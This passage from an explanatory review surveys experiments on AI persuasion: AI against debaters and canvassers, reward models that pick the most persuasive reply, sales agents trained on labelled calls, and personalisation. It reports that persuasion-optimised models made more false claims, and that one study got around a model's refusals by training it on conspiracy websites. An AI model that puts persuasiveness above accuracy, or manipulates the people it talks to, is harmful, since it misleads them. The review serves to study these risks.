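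But in Liu and colleagues' quiz, the length of Claude's messages no longer mattered once the analysis accounted for its words of certainty. Their conversations were much shorter, though, and in half of them the persuader was defending a wrong answer, which may have few good facts to support it. A confident tone could matter more in a quick quiz than in a 14-minute discussion of the monarchy.

If the AI won mainly because it gave more information, its victory is only partly relevant to the argument about missing social signals, since nobody who makes that argument denies that a model can learn checkable facts from text. The tie is more relevant, because an AI limited to human length and speed persuaded strangers as well as some of the world's best debaters did after coaching. In typed conversation, its other abilities made up for any weakness it had in reading people.

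### Raising money

People can change a survey answer without giving anything up, so in their fourth experiment Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether an AI could persuade people to donate money. The people being persuaded received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation that typically lasted ten minutes, could donate any part of it to Save the Children.

The researchers chose Save the Children as the charity to suit the canvassers. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, which had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers again earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes.

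Earlier research had suggested that conversations packed with information are more effective at changing opinions than at producing political action, such as signing a petition. The researchers therefore told the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, to explain instead in concrete terms what an individual donation achieves.

Persuadees who talked to the AI gave 14.7 pence more of their £1, on average, than those who talked to a canvasser. Compared with the control conversation, the AI's effect was more than three times as large as the canvassers'. (The first version of the results, from June 2026, put the AI's lead at 10.8 pence, and some commentary still uses that figure.)

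The June version also reported how persuadees rated their partners on seven things that might lead someone to donate. These included stirring their emotions, helping them plan how to give and making them expect to regret not giving. The AI scored higher than the canvassers on all seven, although its instructions mentioned only the effect of donations. This is some evidence that its skill goes beyond listing facts. But the persuadees gave these ratings after the persuasion, and those who had just decided to donate may have viewed the whole conversation more favourably.

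Beating experienced fundraisers on behalf of a charity they know well is impressive, but the task differed from their usual work. Donors to Save the Children had given AppcoUK's canvassers an average of about £36 of their own money, whereas the persuadees were deciding what to do with a pound they had only just received.

### Months later

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues invited all the persuadees to answer the same questions again. This was about ten months after a typical conversation in the first two experiments and about five months after the contest with the canvassers.

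The AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effects of the human persuaders had also faded substantially. Persuadees from the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and the researchers could no longer detect an effect of the earlier conversation on how much they donated.

A lasting shift of two points from a single 14-minute chat could still matter in a close referendum, but it is far smaller than the effect that made headlines. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, and people who answer an invitation after ten months may differ from those who ignore it.

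The fading also makes the comparison with the canvassers look less complete. Hackenburg and colleagues chose canvassers partly because earlier field experiments had found that their conversations with voters could change political attitudes durably, but in this study the canvassers' effects faded too. Lasting effects may depend on something that typing removes, or these may have been issues on which people drift back to their old opinions. A single conversation also doesn't show what would happen if someone talked to the same AI every week. Repetition might strengthen the AI's effect, or people might grow wary of it, as Liu and colleagues' quiz takers did.

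### Strangers in a chat window

People type more slowly than they talk. A debater who needs 92 seconds to compose 51 words could say them in about 20. If the AI won by supplying more information, a spoken debate would remove much of its advantage, because it would have to speak at a pace the listener could follow. People could also use their voices and faces in a spoken debate, although these added only a little in experiments that compared video with text. Hackenburg and colleagues tested none of this, but mention courtrooms and negotiations as places where standing and rapport might matter more.

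The chat software may also have put people at a disadvantage. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to prevent the use of AI-written text, and human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker answering messages can paste in prepared, fact-checked paragraphs. This would reduce the AI's speed advantage, but if an AI had written the paragraphs, the worker would be less like an independent human opponent.

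The people being persuaded were paid about £12 an hour. Most voters and customers would probably stop reading a stranger's message long before 14 minutes had passed. An AI that makes 37 claims in a conversation may be less persuasive than a canvasser who gets someone to open the door. The experiments also do not show what would happen when more is at stake, such as a vote, a regular donation or a vaccination.

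The researchers did not tell persuadees whether their partner was a person or an AI. They also did not ask persuadees to guess, because most took part several times and the question might have affected later conversations. Withholding the partner's identity makes the comparison of what each side wrote fairer, but the results cannot show how persuasive the AI would have been if the same people had known what it was. Studies of source labels have so far found little reduction in persuasion.

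Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians might do better than debaters and canvassers. Outsiders will have trouble finding out exactly what the AI did better, because the researchers have released only 24 example transcripts. AISI does not share the rest, which often contain personal details and could be used to train a more persuasive model.

All the persuaders were strangers to the people they wrote to, so the experiments did not test messages between people who know each other. Much persuasion by text is of this kind, and Hackenburg and colleagues point to research suggesting that it can be unusually effective, as when friends text one another about voting. A friend's message may contain no facts. For example, "Are you coming to vote with me?" would score zero for claim density.

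## Models trained on the results of persuasion

The models that competed with debaters and canvassers had undergone post-training, so their success does not show how much they learned from text alone. Researchers can estimate how much feedback adds by training a model on records of which messages worked and measuring how much more persuasive it becomes.

Records of the results of persuasion are usually text too. For example, a company might store the transcript of a sales call with a note that the customer bought the policy. The note records the result of the call, which is information that ordinary writing lacks. Text that comes with an outcome like this is called labelled text.

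People who say that a model cannot learn persuasion from text may mean that even text labelled with outcomes is insufficient, because what matters happens in voices, faces and relationships. Or they may mean only that unlabelled text is insufficient, because a reader cannot tell which pitches worked. A model that became a good persuader by studying labelled transcripts would refute the first claim but not the second.

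### Size and instructions

Before those contests, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments in Britain to find out what makes a language model persuasive. As in the contests, people rated a political position out of 100 before and after a typed conversation. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues. They had 76,977 participants, some counted more than once, and Hackenburg and colleagues put the number of different people at 42,357.

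Conversations persuaded people more than single messages did. People who chatted with GPT-4o moved 2.9 points further than people who read a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.6 points. This is stronger evidence than the earlier meta-analysis, which compared separate studies and found no significant benefit from conversation. But the chats lasted nine minutes on average, so the models could make many more arguments. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

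To measure the effect of size, the researchers gave ten open models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, the same training in ordinary conversation, none of it aimed at persuasion. The smallest model moved people 1.2 points and the largest 8.7. On average, each tenfold increase in pretraining compute went with a gain of 1.8 points.

Larger commercial models were not reliably more persuasive than smaller ones. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two are thought to be the same size. The researchers' estimates imply that even a hundredfold increase in computing would add only 3.2 points. The gain must have come from post-training, but outsiders do not know what OpenAI changed, and the company may not have been trying to make the model more persuasive.

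The researchers also gave the models one of eight sets of instructions at random. Models told to lead with new facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points of models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Models told to appeal to the person's moral values, or to draw out the person's views before arguing, did worse than those told only to be persuasive.

An instruction doesn't give a model a new skill, so the models could already argue well from facts. But they apparently did not identify this as their best method. One of the eight sets of instructions described all the strategies and let the model choose, and it also did worse than the instruction to use facts. This is what one would expect from a model trained on a lot of persuasive writing without information about which of it worked.

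### Choosing the most persuasive reply

Hackenburg and colleagues then gave some models that missing information by means of a reward model, a second model that scores what the first one writes. They built and used it as follows:

1. They collected 56,283 conversations from the first experiment, along with each person's ratings before and after.
2. They cut every conversation into partial ones, consisting of the first turn, the first two turns and so on.
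3. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to read a partial conversation and predict how persuasive the whole conversation would turn out to be. It also had to predict the person's next message, whether the person had given the latest message a thumbs-up, and how the person would rate the conversation. These extra tasks made it less likely to memorise the examples.
4. In new conversations, the persuading model wrote 12 possible replies at each turn, or 20 in the third experiment.
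5. The reward model scored every reply, and the software sent the one with the highest score. The person never saw the others.

Suppose someone says that a higher pension age would be unfair to builders. The three candidate replies are figures on life expectancy, a question about what the government should cut instead, and a concession that includes a suggested exemption for manual workers. If the reward model predicts final shifts of 7, 5 and 9 points respectively, the system sends the third reply.

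The persuading model's parameters don't change, so the whole gain comes from selection. The possible gain depends on how much the candidates differ, and if they are nearly identical, even a perfect reward model adds almost nothing. If their persuasiveness follows a bell curve and the reward model ranks them perfectly, the best of 12 will on average be 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 will be 1.87 above it.

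The reward model added 2.3 points to the two open Llama models' average effect of 7.3 points. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to 9, which matches the study's headline claim that post-training increased persuasiveness by up to 51%. It became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more uniform replies, which would give the reward model less variety to select from.

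The researchers also tried a simpler method, training the Llama models to imitate 9,270 successful conversations. To select these, they predicted each person's final rating from details such as their starting view and background, then kept the quarter of conversations in which the actual rating exceeded the prediction by the most. Imitation added 0.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Some of the conversations had probably succeeded because the person happened to be open to persuasion that day, and copying those would teach the model nothing useful. The reward model had the advantage of being trained on failures as well as successes.

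With the reward model, the Llama models made 1.15 more fact-checkable claims per conversation. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, the extra claims would explain about a third of a point of the 2.3-point gain. The reward model therefore seems to have captured much besides the number of facts, such as which fact answered the person's last message. This calculation is rough, though, and across all the conditions in the experiments, claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

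### The cost in accuracy

The reward model predicted how people would react, so a false claim could score as well as a true one if it was equally persuasive. To check accuracy, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not, but most of the changes that made models more persuasive reduced this share.

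| Change in training | Persuasive effect, in points | Share of claims rated accurate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model added to the Llama models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Llama models imitate successful conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |

Instructions could lower accuracy too. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions.

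The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims than under the ordinary instruction to use facts, but it was no more persuasive. AISI suggests that a model that has to keep producing facts may run out of reliable ones and start using weaker material.

The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions. It was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for an average condition. Among people who had disagreed with the position at first, the combination's effect was 26.1 points. These conversations contained about 22 claims each, of which 30%, or about seven, were inaccurate. An average conversation contained between five and six claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

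### One training stage at a time

A smaller experiment from October 2026 suggests the opposite about the value of labels. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in three stages and tested its writing after each. They first used text from conspiracy websites, because training on it overcame the original model's frequent refusals to write persuasive messages. The second stage used arguments that Anthropic had collected for an earlier study, without information about how well they had worked, and the third added that information.

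For the last stage, the researchers used readers' ratings from before and after each argument to pair a more successful argument with a less successful one for the same claim. Training then made the winning argument more probable relative to the losing one. If g is the change in the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, training tries to minimise

(g − 1/(2τ))²

The researchers choose the value of τ. When τ is 0.5, the target for g is 1, which means the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's should rise to about 2.7 times its value before training.

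The researchers showed 835 Americans short texts on ten issues, such as whether Washington, DC should become a state. One group read neutral texts, and the others read texts from the Llama model at one of its stages or from GPT-4.

| Source of the texts | Average change in attitude, on the study's scale |
|---|---|
| Neutral texts | 0.056 |
| Llama after conspiracy websites | 0.103 |
| Llama after unlabelled arguments | 0.178 |
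| Llama after pairs based on ratings | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Training on unlabelled arguments increased the model's effect by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the conspiracy stage. Adding the ratings increased it by another 0.03, too little to distinguish from chance. Taken at face value, this suggests that a model can learn to persuade from examples of people trying to persuade, and that knowing which attempts succeeded helps little.

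Dalmiere and colleagues note that failing to find a difference does not show that the ratings were useless, and there are other reasons for caution. The pairs came from the same collection as the unlabelled arguments, so the last stage of training offered the model little new writing. That stage also adjusted the model in steps at most a tenth as large as before, and the researchers chose its settings by checking whether the output was coherent, not whether it persuaded anyone. They did not test the Llama model without the conspiracy training, so the unlabelled arguments may partly have repaired damage from that training. GPT-4's failure to beat neutral texts is also odd, because in another experiment its messages were about as persuasive as those of human experts.

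### Learning from sales staff

Companies that sell by phone or chat already have labelled text, because they know which conversations ended in a sale. They may also know which staff sell the most. Kaewtawee, Modecrua and colleagues (2025) used this second kind of label in *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales*. The researchers, who work for an AI company, sampled about 1,000 calls, separated the best agents from the average ones and turned the best calls into a written manual. They gave the manual to a general voice model as its instructions.

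Seven evaluators scored recordings of the AI and of human agents without knowing which was which. The AI did about as well as people at introducing itself and explaining the product, but worse at handling objections and pushing for a sale. This was partly because its instructions never clearly said that the aim of the call was to book an appointment, and stressed politeness so heavily that the AI let customers ramble. After the researchers fixed the instructions and trained the model on a few dozen examples, its scores for objections and sales drive rose by about 20%, though it remained slightly behind people with the most difficult customer. Actors played the customers from scripts, so the scores do not measure whether real customers would have bought anything.

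#### A trial on 100 websites

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) tested a sales agent, Javo, on real customers. Javo is an open model with 32 billion parameters that learned from 4.6 million commercial conversations. It first learned to write what the seller said next, whether or not the customer went on to buy. It then learned from 190,000 pairs of replies made at similar points in different conversations. In each pair, one reply came before progress, such as a booking, and the other before the customer stalled or left. Only 17.4% of the conversations came with a separate record of the outcome.

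From May to September 2026, software on 100 websites randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to different versions of the site. Some visitors saw no sales agent, some could chat with Javo, and some could chat with GPT-5.2, the general model that had done best on a sales test in April. Both models used the same chat window, product data and safeguards, and both told visitors that they were AI. A sales trainer wrote extra instructions for GPT-5.2 so that Javo would not win merely because it was better prepared. On 20 sites, a further group could chat with the company's own sales staff.

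| Javo compared with | Outcome | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | Revenue per visitor | +10.0% | +5.1% to +14.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | Share of chatting visitors who bought, booked or became a sales lead | +21.6% | +16.9% to +26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Revenue per visitor | +16.9% | +11.2% to +22.6% |
| Human staff | Share of chatting visitors who bought, booked or became a sales lead | +0.5% | −5.0% to +6.0% |

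Of the visitors who chatted with Javo, 11.26% bought, booked or became a lead, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with human staff. Customers also rated the two about equally, but a conversation cost 6 cents with Javo and $3.40 with a person. The comparison with people is less reliable than the one with GPT-5.2, because visitors could see whether they would be chatting with a person or an AI before they typed anything, so different kinds of customer may have chosen each.

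Javo also behaved more like the staff than GPT-5.2 did. It asked about a customer's needs before recommending anything in 82% of conversations, compared with 81% for the staff and 61% for GPT-5.2. It resolved an objection in 60%, compared with 57% for the staff and 39% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 had instructions to do both, so training on sales conversations seems to have taught Javo habits that instructions did not reliably produce.

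Tannenbaum, the paper's only author, is the founder and chief executive of the company that operates Javo, and many of the websites came from Tannenbaum's network of clients and agencies. The paper also has some inconsistencies. It gives the same number of visitors, 8.2 million, for both the revenue result, which covers 85 sites, and a result that covers all 100. The plan counted Javo as no worse than human staff if it fell short by up to 10%, while the results use a limit of 7%, though Javo meets both limits.

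The revenue figures are harder to explain. If Javo earned 10.0% more per visitor than no agent and 16.9% more than GPT-5.2, then GPT-5.2 earned about 6% less than no agent. The margins of error allow for a smaller loss or none, but a helpful chat window would not normally reduce sales.

Only 8% of visitors used the chat, and the rest had the same experience with either model. The 16.9% difference in revenue must therefore come from the chat users. If they bought 21.6% more often with Javo and spent the same amount per order, they would have to account for 78% of all revenue. They might instead have placed much larger orders with Javo. Until someone explains these figures, the similarity between Javo and human staff is more believable than the size of Javo's revenue advantage.

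#### What each stage of training added

The trial used only the finished version of Javo, so it cannot separate the effect of the labels from that of the conversations. Tannenbaum compared earlier versions on a sales test with simulated customers, scored from 0 to 10:

- the original model scored 5.73
- after learning to imitate sellers, it scored 6.51
- after learning from the pairs of successful and unsuccessful replies as well, it scored 7.13
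- after a final set of examples that taught it to respect each site's rules, it scored 7.01

Imitation added 0.78 points and the pairs added 0.62, so the labels contributed a little under half of the improvement. Human sellers with five or more years of experience scored 6.88 on part of the same test. But simulated customers are a poor guide to real ones. Tannenbaum cites earlier work in which two simulators' scores for the same models correlated at only 0.24.

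### How far unlabelled text goes

Labels helped the Llama models and probably helped Javo, and all of these models learned from written conversations. This is good evidence that text is sufficient, at least for typed persuasion between strangers. It is less clear that models need the labels. The two Llama models moved people 7.3 points before the reward model was added and 9.6 points with it, so they achieved about three-quarters of the final effect without it.

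The best comparison is between the largest Llama model and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which used about the same amount of computing. The Llama model, trained in ordinary conversation with no feedback on persuasion, moved people 8.7 points. GPT-4o, which had been through OpenAI's full post-training, moved them 8.4. Some human feedback may still have reached the Llama model indirectly, since developers often use an existing chatbot to write example conversations. Even so, a model can evidently become fairly persuasive without feedback on which messages worked.

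One reason may be that unlabelled text often contains outcomes. For example, a sales transcript that ends with "All right, put me down for two" shows that the pitch worked, even without a separate label.

But a label alone does not show that a particular reply caused the outcome. For example, sellers may mention delivery dates only to people who have nearly decided to buy. This problem is behind Bisk and colleagues' case for learning by taking part. Tannenbaum tried to reduce it by pairing replies from similar points in a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues went further by testing the reward model's choices on new people chosen at random, and found that those choices persuaded more.

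A model also learns to produce whatever outcome the label records. The reward model learned from ratings people gave right after a chat, when the effect was strongest. A developer who wanted lasting changes of mind would need ratings collected weeks later, which are expensive to get because many participants don't return.

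## Messages tailored to the listener

A reward model can learn which replies persuade people in general. If persuasion also depends on understanding the individual listener, a persuader should do better with information about that person. Researchers have tested this by giving randomly chosen persuaders facts about the people they are trying to persuade. One well-known experiment seemed to show that these facts help a lot, but larger experiments have found little or no benefit.

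### Debates with and without personal details

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 Americans take part in 600 online debates of about ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant defended a randomly chosen side against either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use this information to choose more convincing arguments. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

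The results below compare each kind of opponent with a human who had no personal facts.

| Opponent | Change in the odds of greater agreement with the opponent | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal facts | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without them | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal facts | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

The 81.2% figure is a rise in odds, not in the number of people GPT-4 persuaded. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. Here the event is finishing the debate above a given level of agreement with the opponent, such as 3. Suppose 20% of people who debate a human finish above that level. Their odds are 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25. Raising the odds by 81.2% gives 0.453, which corresponds to a share of 0.453 / 1.453, or 31.2%, a rise of about 11 percentage points. The same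 rise in odds would take a share of 5% to 8.7% and a share of 50% to 64.4%.

In a simpler analysis, people who debated GPT-4 when it had personal facts about them moved 0.36 points further towards their opponent's side on the five-point scale. This gap arose partly because people in the other groups tended to move towards the side they had been defending.

Isolating the effect of the personal facts requires comparing GPT-4 with them to GPT-4 without them. The ratio of their odds is 1.812 / 1.219, an increase of 48.7%. The original article called this difference statistically significant, with a P value of 0.04, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) explained in *Author Correction* that this value came from a calculation error and should be 0.07. The confidence interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the facts may have had no effect or may have more than doubled the odds. The researchers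 now advise caution about attributing GPT-4's success to personalisation.

It is also unclear how the facts would have helped. GPT-4 wrote in much the same style with and without them. Salvi and colleagues suspect that it raised different issues with different people. The human debaters gained nothing detectable from the same facts, but they had no extra time to read them and decide how to use them.

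### Similar arguments, delivered differently

Argyle, Busby and colleagues, in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), describe two experiments that mainly tested delivery. One asked 1,862 Americans about immigration, and the other asked 1,819 about teachers bringing their political views into the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing opinion in one of four ways:

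- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to the person's opinions and background, including religion, income, occupation and home town
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued directly
- a six-turn motivational interview, in which it asked questions meant to bring out the person's own reasons for thinking differently

Control groups read or chatted about board games. The researchers wanted to see whether tailoring had changed the arguments as well as their presentation. They had another model summarise each text's main argument in a sentence, then compared the summaries' meanings. The arguments were largely the same in all four groups.

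Most of the approaches shifted attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Neither tailored messages nor direct conversation did better than generic messages. Motivational interviewing was often the weakest approach and had no clear effect on attitudes to immigration. The experiments were large enough to detect an advantage of about 2 points, but not necessarily one of 1 point, which would still be a quarter or more of the total effect.

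This result is consistent with the explanation that Salvi and colleagues proposed. If tailoring helps by changing which issues come up, it should have little effect when the arguments stay the same. But GPT-4 was free to change its arguments. It made much the same case to everyone, even though its instructions were to make the strongest case to a particular person.

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, controlled the arguments more strictly. They asked 407 people in Britain to judge a budget for a flood barrier in a fictional city. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 gave everyone the same prewritten objections to the experts' recommendation, but for some people it explained the objections with analogies from their work, studies or hobbies. When the assistant had a neutral tone, it reduced confidence in the experts by about 7 points less with these analogies than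 without them, on a scale of 0 to 100. When it had a warm tone, the analogies did not make it less effective.

The analogies made the answers about 21 words longer without adding evidence, which may have diluted the argument. The assistant also announced that it was using the person's background, instead of simply picking a suitable example as a tactful persuader would, and this may have made people suspicious.

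### A benefit of less than half a point

Only a very large experiment can reliably detect a small benefit from tailoring. In their study of 19 models, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using personal information. First, they put each person's initial rating and written explanation of it into the model's instructions. Second, they trained models on conversations labelled with this information and nine demographic and political facts. Third, they gave the same information to a reward model that selected replies.

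On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than 1 point. The benefit is probably real, but it is about a fifth of what the same models gained when told to use facts and evidence.

The models without personal information could still learn about people from their replies. The 0.43 points therefore measure the value of having that information beforehand, which is smaller when a model can learn what matters during the conversation. A persuader who sends a single message can't learn from replies, but Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from personal information in that setting either.

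Studies without an untailored group can easily overstate the effect of personalisation. Yazan and colleagues describe three political experiments by Lin and co-workers in which chatbots tailored their answers to every participant. A later analysis of the conversations identified personalisation as the most effective strategy. When the researchers ran a fourth experiment in which some participants received untailored answers, they found no significant difference between the two groups.

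### Donation appeals written for someone else

Tailoring can also improve a message for reasons unrelated to the reader. Someone who imagines a particular person while writing may write more vividly than someone who addresses the general public. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, controlled for this with falsely personalised messages, which are tailored to a different sort of person from the reader.

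The two experiments had 658 and 642 American participants. Each participant read six short posts asking for donations to cancer research charities, three written by people and three by GPT-4.5. Each set of three included one generic post, one tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and one tailored to someone with roughly the opposite profile. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man would see a post meant for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman. Participants could keep a bonus of 10 cents or divide it among the charities.

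The same post could suit one reader and be wrong for another, so comparing accurate with false personalisation isolates the effect of the fit between message and reader. Comparing both with the generic posts helps to show whether a good fit attracts donations or a bad fit puts people off.

In the first experiment, accurately personalised posts raised no more than generic ones, but more than falsely personalised ones. In the second, participants gave an average of 13.7% of the bonus to each accurately personalised post, 11.1% to each generic one and 11.0% to each falsely personalised one. The gain from accurate personalisation was statistically significant but amounted to about a quarter of a cent. GPT-4.5's posts raised slightly more than the human ones in both experiments, and the researchers found no sign that this advantage depended on personalisation.

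Caffier and colleagues suggest that personalisation worked in the second experiment because the human writers knew their readers better. In the first, 16 people with training in behavioural science wrote for all the groups. In the second, 164 members of the public wrote for people like themselves, and the ten whose posts did best won $10 each. That difference cannot explain the results for GPT-4.5, whose posts were the same in both experiments. Personalising them made almost no difference to donations in the first experiment, but in the second the benefit was close to significant. Chance, or some difference between the two groups of readers, may be a better explanation.

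Readers also rated each post's persuasiveness from 1 to 7. In the second experiment, GPT-4.5's generic and personalised posts scored almost the same, at 4.94 and 4.93, but its falsely personalised posts scored only 4.55. Ratings of the human posts did not differ significantly. GPT-4.5 evidently used the demographic facts strongly enough to put off readers who didn't fit them, but its correctly personalised posts were no more convincing than the generic ones.

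### Richer information and live signals

A friend or an experienced salesperson notices much more than age and party. Teeny and Matz, as summarised by Yazan and colleagues, argue that personalisation should use traits that matter more to people's thinking, such as personality and moral values. Some evidence supports them. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* tested messages that ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles. Of 33 effects, 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that political advertisements tailored to personality kept an advantage even after a warning about the tailoring. But *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026) found no detectable link between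 tailoring a message to someone's personality and that person's immediate rating of it.

Knowing more about listeners does not always make them more receptive. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some chatbots had a summary of a long survey about the person's life and personality, others could remember earlier conversations, and the rest had neither. People noticed the personalisation, but after the first conversation they were less inclined to take advice from either kind of personalised chatbot, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. The chatbots with memory had nothing to remember on the first day, so the instructions to personalise may have put people off, whatever the chatbots knew. The gap narrowed over the five days for the chatbots with the survey summary.

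Using a profile compiled in advance also differs from noticing how someone is reacting. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to noticing reactions in *Sensed but Not Told*, in which 24 people spoke to a chatbot through a virtual-reality headset. In half the conversations, the headset gave the chatbot measures of the person's heart rate and pupil size during each reply. People moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of these conversations, compared with 26% of the others.

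This is a large difference, and heart rate is a signal that a transcript leaves out. But only the chatbot with the measurements had instructions to infer the person's state of mind and choose a suitable tone, so the instructions may have produced some or all of the effect. That chatbot also asked fewer questions, which could have made it sound more confident. Researchers could test this with false personalisation, by giving a chatbot the same instructions but another person's heart rate. If it persuaded people just as well, access to the listener's own heart rate would not explain the effect.

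### Why personal facts add so little

A small benefit from tailoring has at least three possible explanations. Demographic facts may be a poor substitute for knowing someone, models may use good information badly, or what persuades people may vary less than is often assumed.

Three different causes can produce the same small gain from tailoring. Suppose a campaign has one message about cost and another about fairness, and each suits half the population. A suitable message moves someone 10 points and an unsuitable one moves them 4, so sending everyone the same message moves people 7 points on average. If demographic facts identify the suitable message only 60% of the time, choosing by those facts raises the average to 7.6. The average is also 7.6 if a model has detailed information about each person but still chooses correctly only 60% of the time. It is 7.6 again if the model always chooses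 correctly but people differ so little that suitable messages move them 7.6 points and unsuitable ones 6.4. If an experiment measures only the 0.6-point gain, researchers cannot tell which cause produced it.

The first explanation is plausible because age and party leave out most differences between people. But Hackenburg and colleagues also gave models each person's own reasons for their opinions, which are much more informative about what might change their mind, and the benefit was still less than a point.

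GPT-4's tendency to make the same case to everyone suggests that models may use personal facts badly. Choosing messages by measured results may work better than asking a model to imagine what someone would like. MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* reports that choosing political advertisements by one attribute, such as party, can be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best advertisement. Finer tailoring had limits, though, and a 70% improvement on a weak advertisement may be only a few points. The personalised reward model also learned from measured results, and it gained little.

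More evidence supports the idea that people respond similarly. Climate Advocacy Lab summarises 59 experiments with 34,000 people during the 2016 US presidential election, in which the effects of campaign advertisements varied little with the circumstances. But those advertisements persuaded hardly anyone, so their effects had little room to vary. Argyle and colleagues grouped people by initial opinion and found no group for which one of their four approaches was clearly best. In political discussions with strangers, a good general argument may already contain most of what would persuade each person. The donation experiments suggest that people differ more in what puts them off than in what persuades them, so knowing the listener may help mainly by preventing mistakes.

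### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better experiment would first measure how much people differ in which arguments persuade them. Each participant could read messages on 20 issues, each using a randomly chosen kind of argument, such as cost, fairness, expert opinion or a personal story. If someone responded best to stories across ten of the issues, researchers could check whether the same was true across the other ten. Without such consistency, there would be little basis for tailoring these kinds of argument to individuals.

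Participants would then read one message on each of several new issues. All the messages would come from the same prewritten collection, so only the method of choosing would vary between randomly assigned groups:

- the message that works best on average
- the message that suits the person's own earlier responses
- the message that a statistical formula selects from demographic facts, after training on other people's responses
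- the message that a language model selects from the same demographic facts
- the message that a language model selects after reading a long interview with the person

If choosing messages by people's own responses barely beat using the best general message, people probably differ little in what persuades them. If it did much better but the statistical formula did not, demographic facts are a poor substitute for knowing how a person responds. If the formula beat the language model with the same facts, the model is using them badly. The interview group would show whether richer information helps.

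Experiments need more people to detect a smaller benefit from tailoring. If people's changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, an experiment with one response per person needs about 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 3 points, and about 17,000 for a gain of 0.6 points. Smaller studies could therefore disagree even if the true benefit were the same in all of them.

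Researchers could also add a group in which a close friend of each participant chooses the message, without telling the participant who chose it. The friend would know far more about the participant than a demographic profile contains, but the participant could not respond to the friendship. If these messages worked no better than the general one, any advantage that friends have in persuading each other would be more likely to come from the relationship than from knowing what to say.

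## When people know the persuader is an AI

An AI might lose much of its influence once people know it is an AI, because it lacks a friend's standing and some people dislike hearing from a machine. Researchers test this by labeling messages with their source.

An AI label can change how people rate the source or the message, how far they change their minds, and whether they engage by reading on, replying or staying on the phone. One of these can change without the others. A voter may think less of a leaflet because an AI wrote it and still be persuaded by it. Another may throw the leaflet away on seeing the label, even though reading it would have convinced them. Most survey experiments reveal little about engagement because participants are paid to read or reply.

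### The same message under different labels

In a 2024 experiment, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-generated message in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes (*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 2026). They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a policy expert had, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it. They chose rarely discussed policies so that opinions would be easy to change.

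Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The labels made no significant difference, even though 94.6% of people who saw the AI label believed it, as did 89.3% of those who saw the human label.

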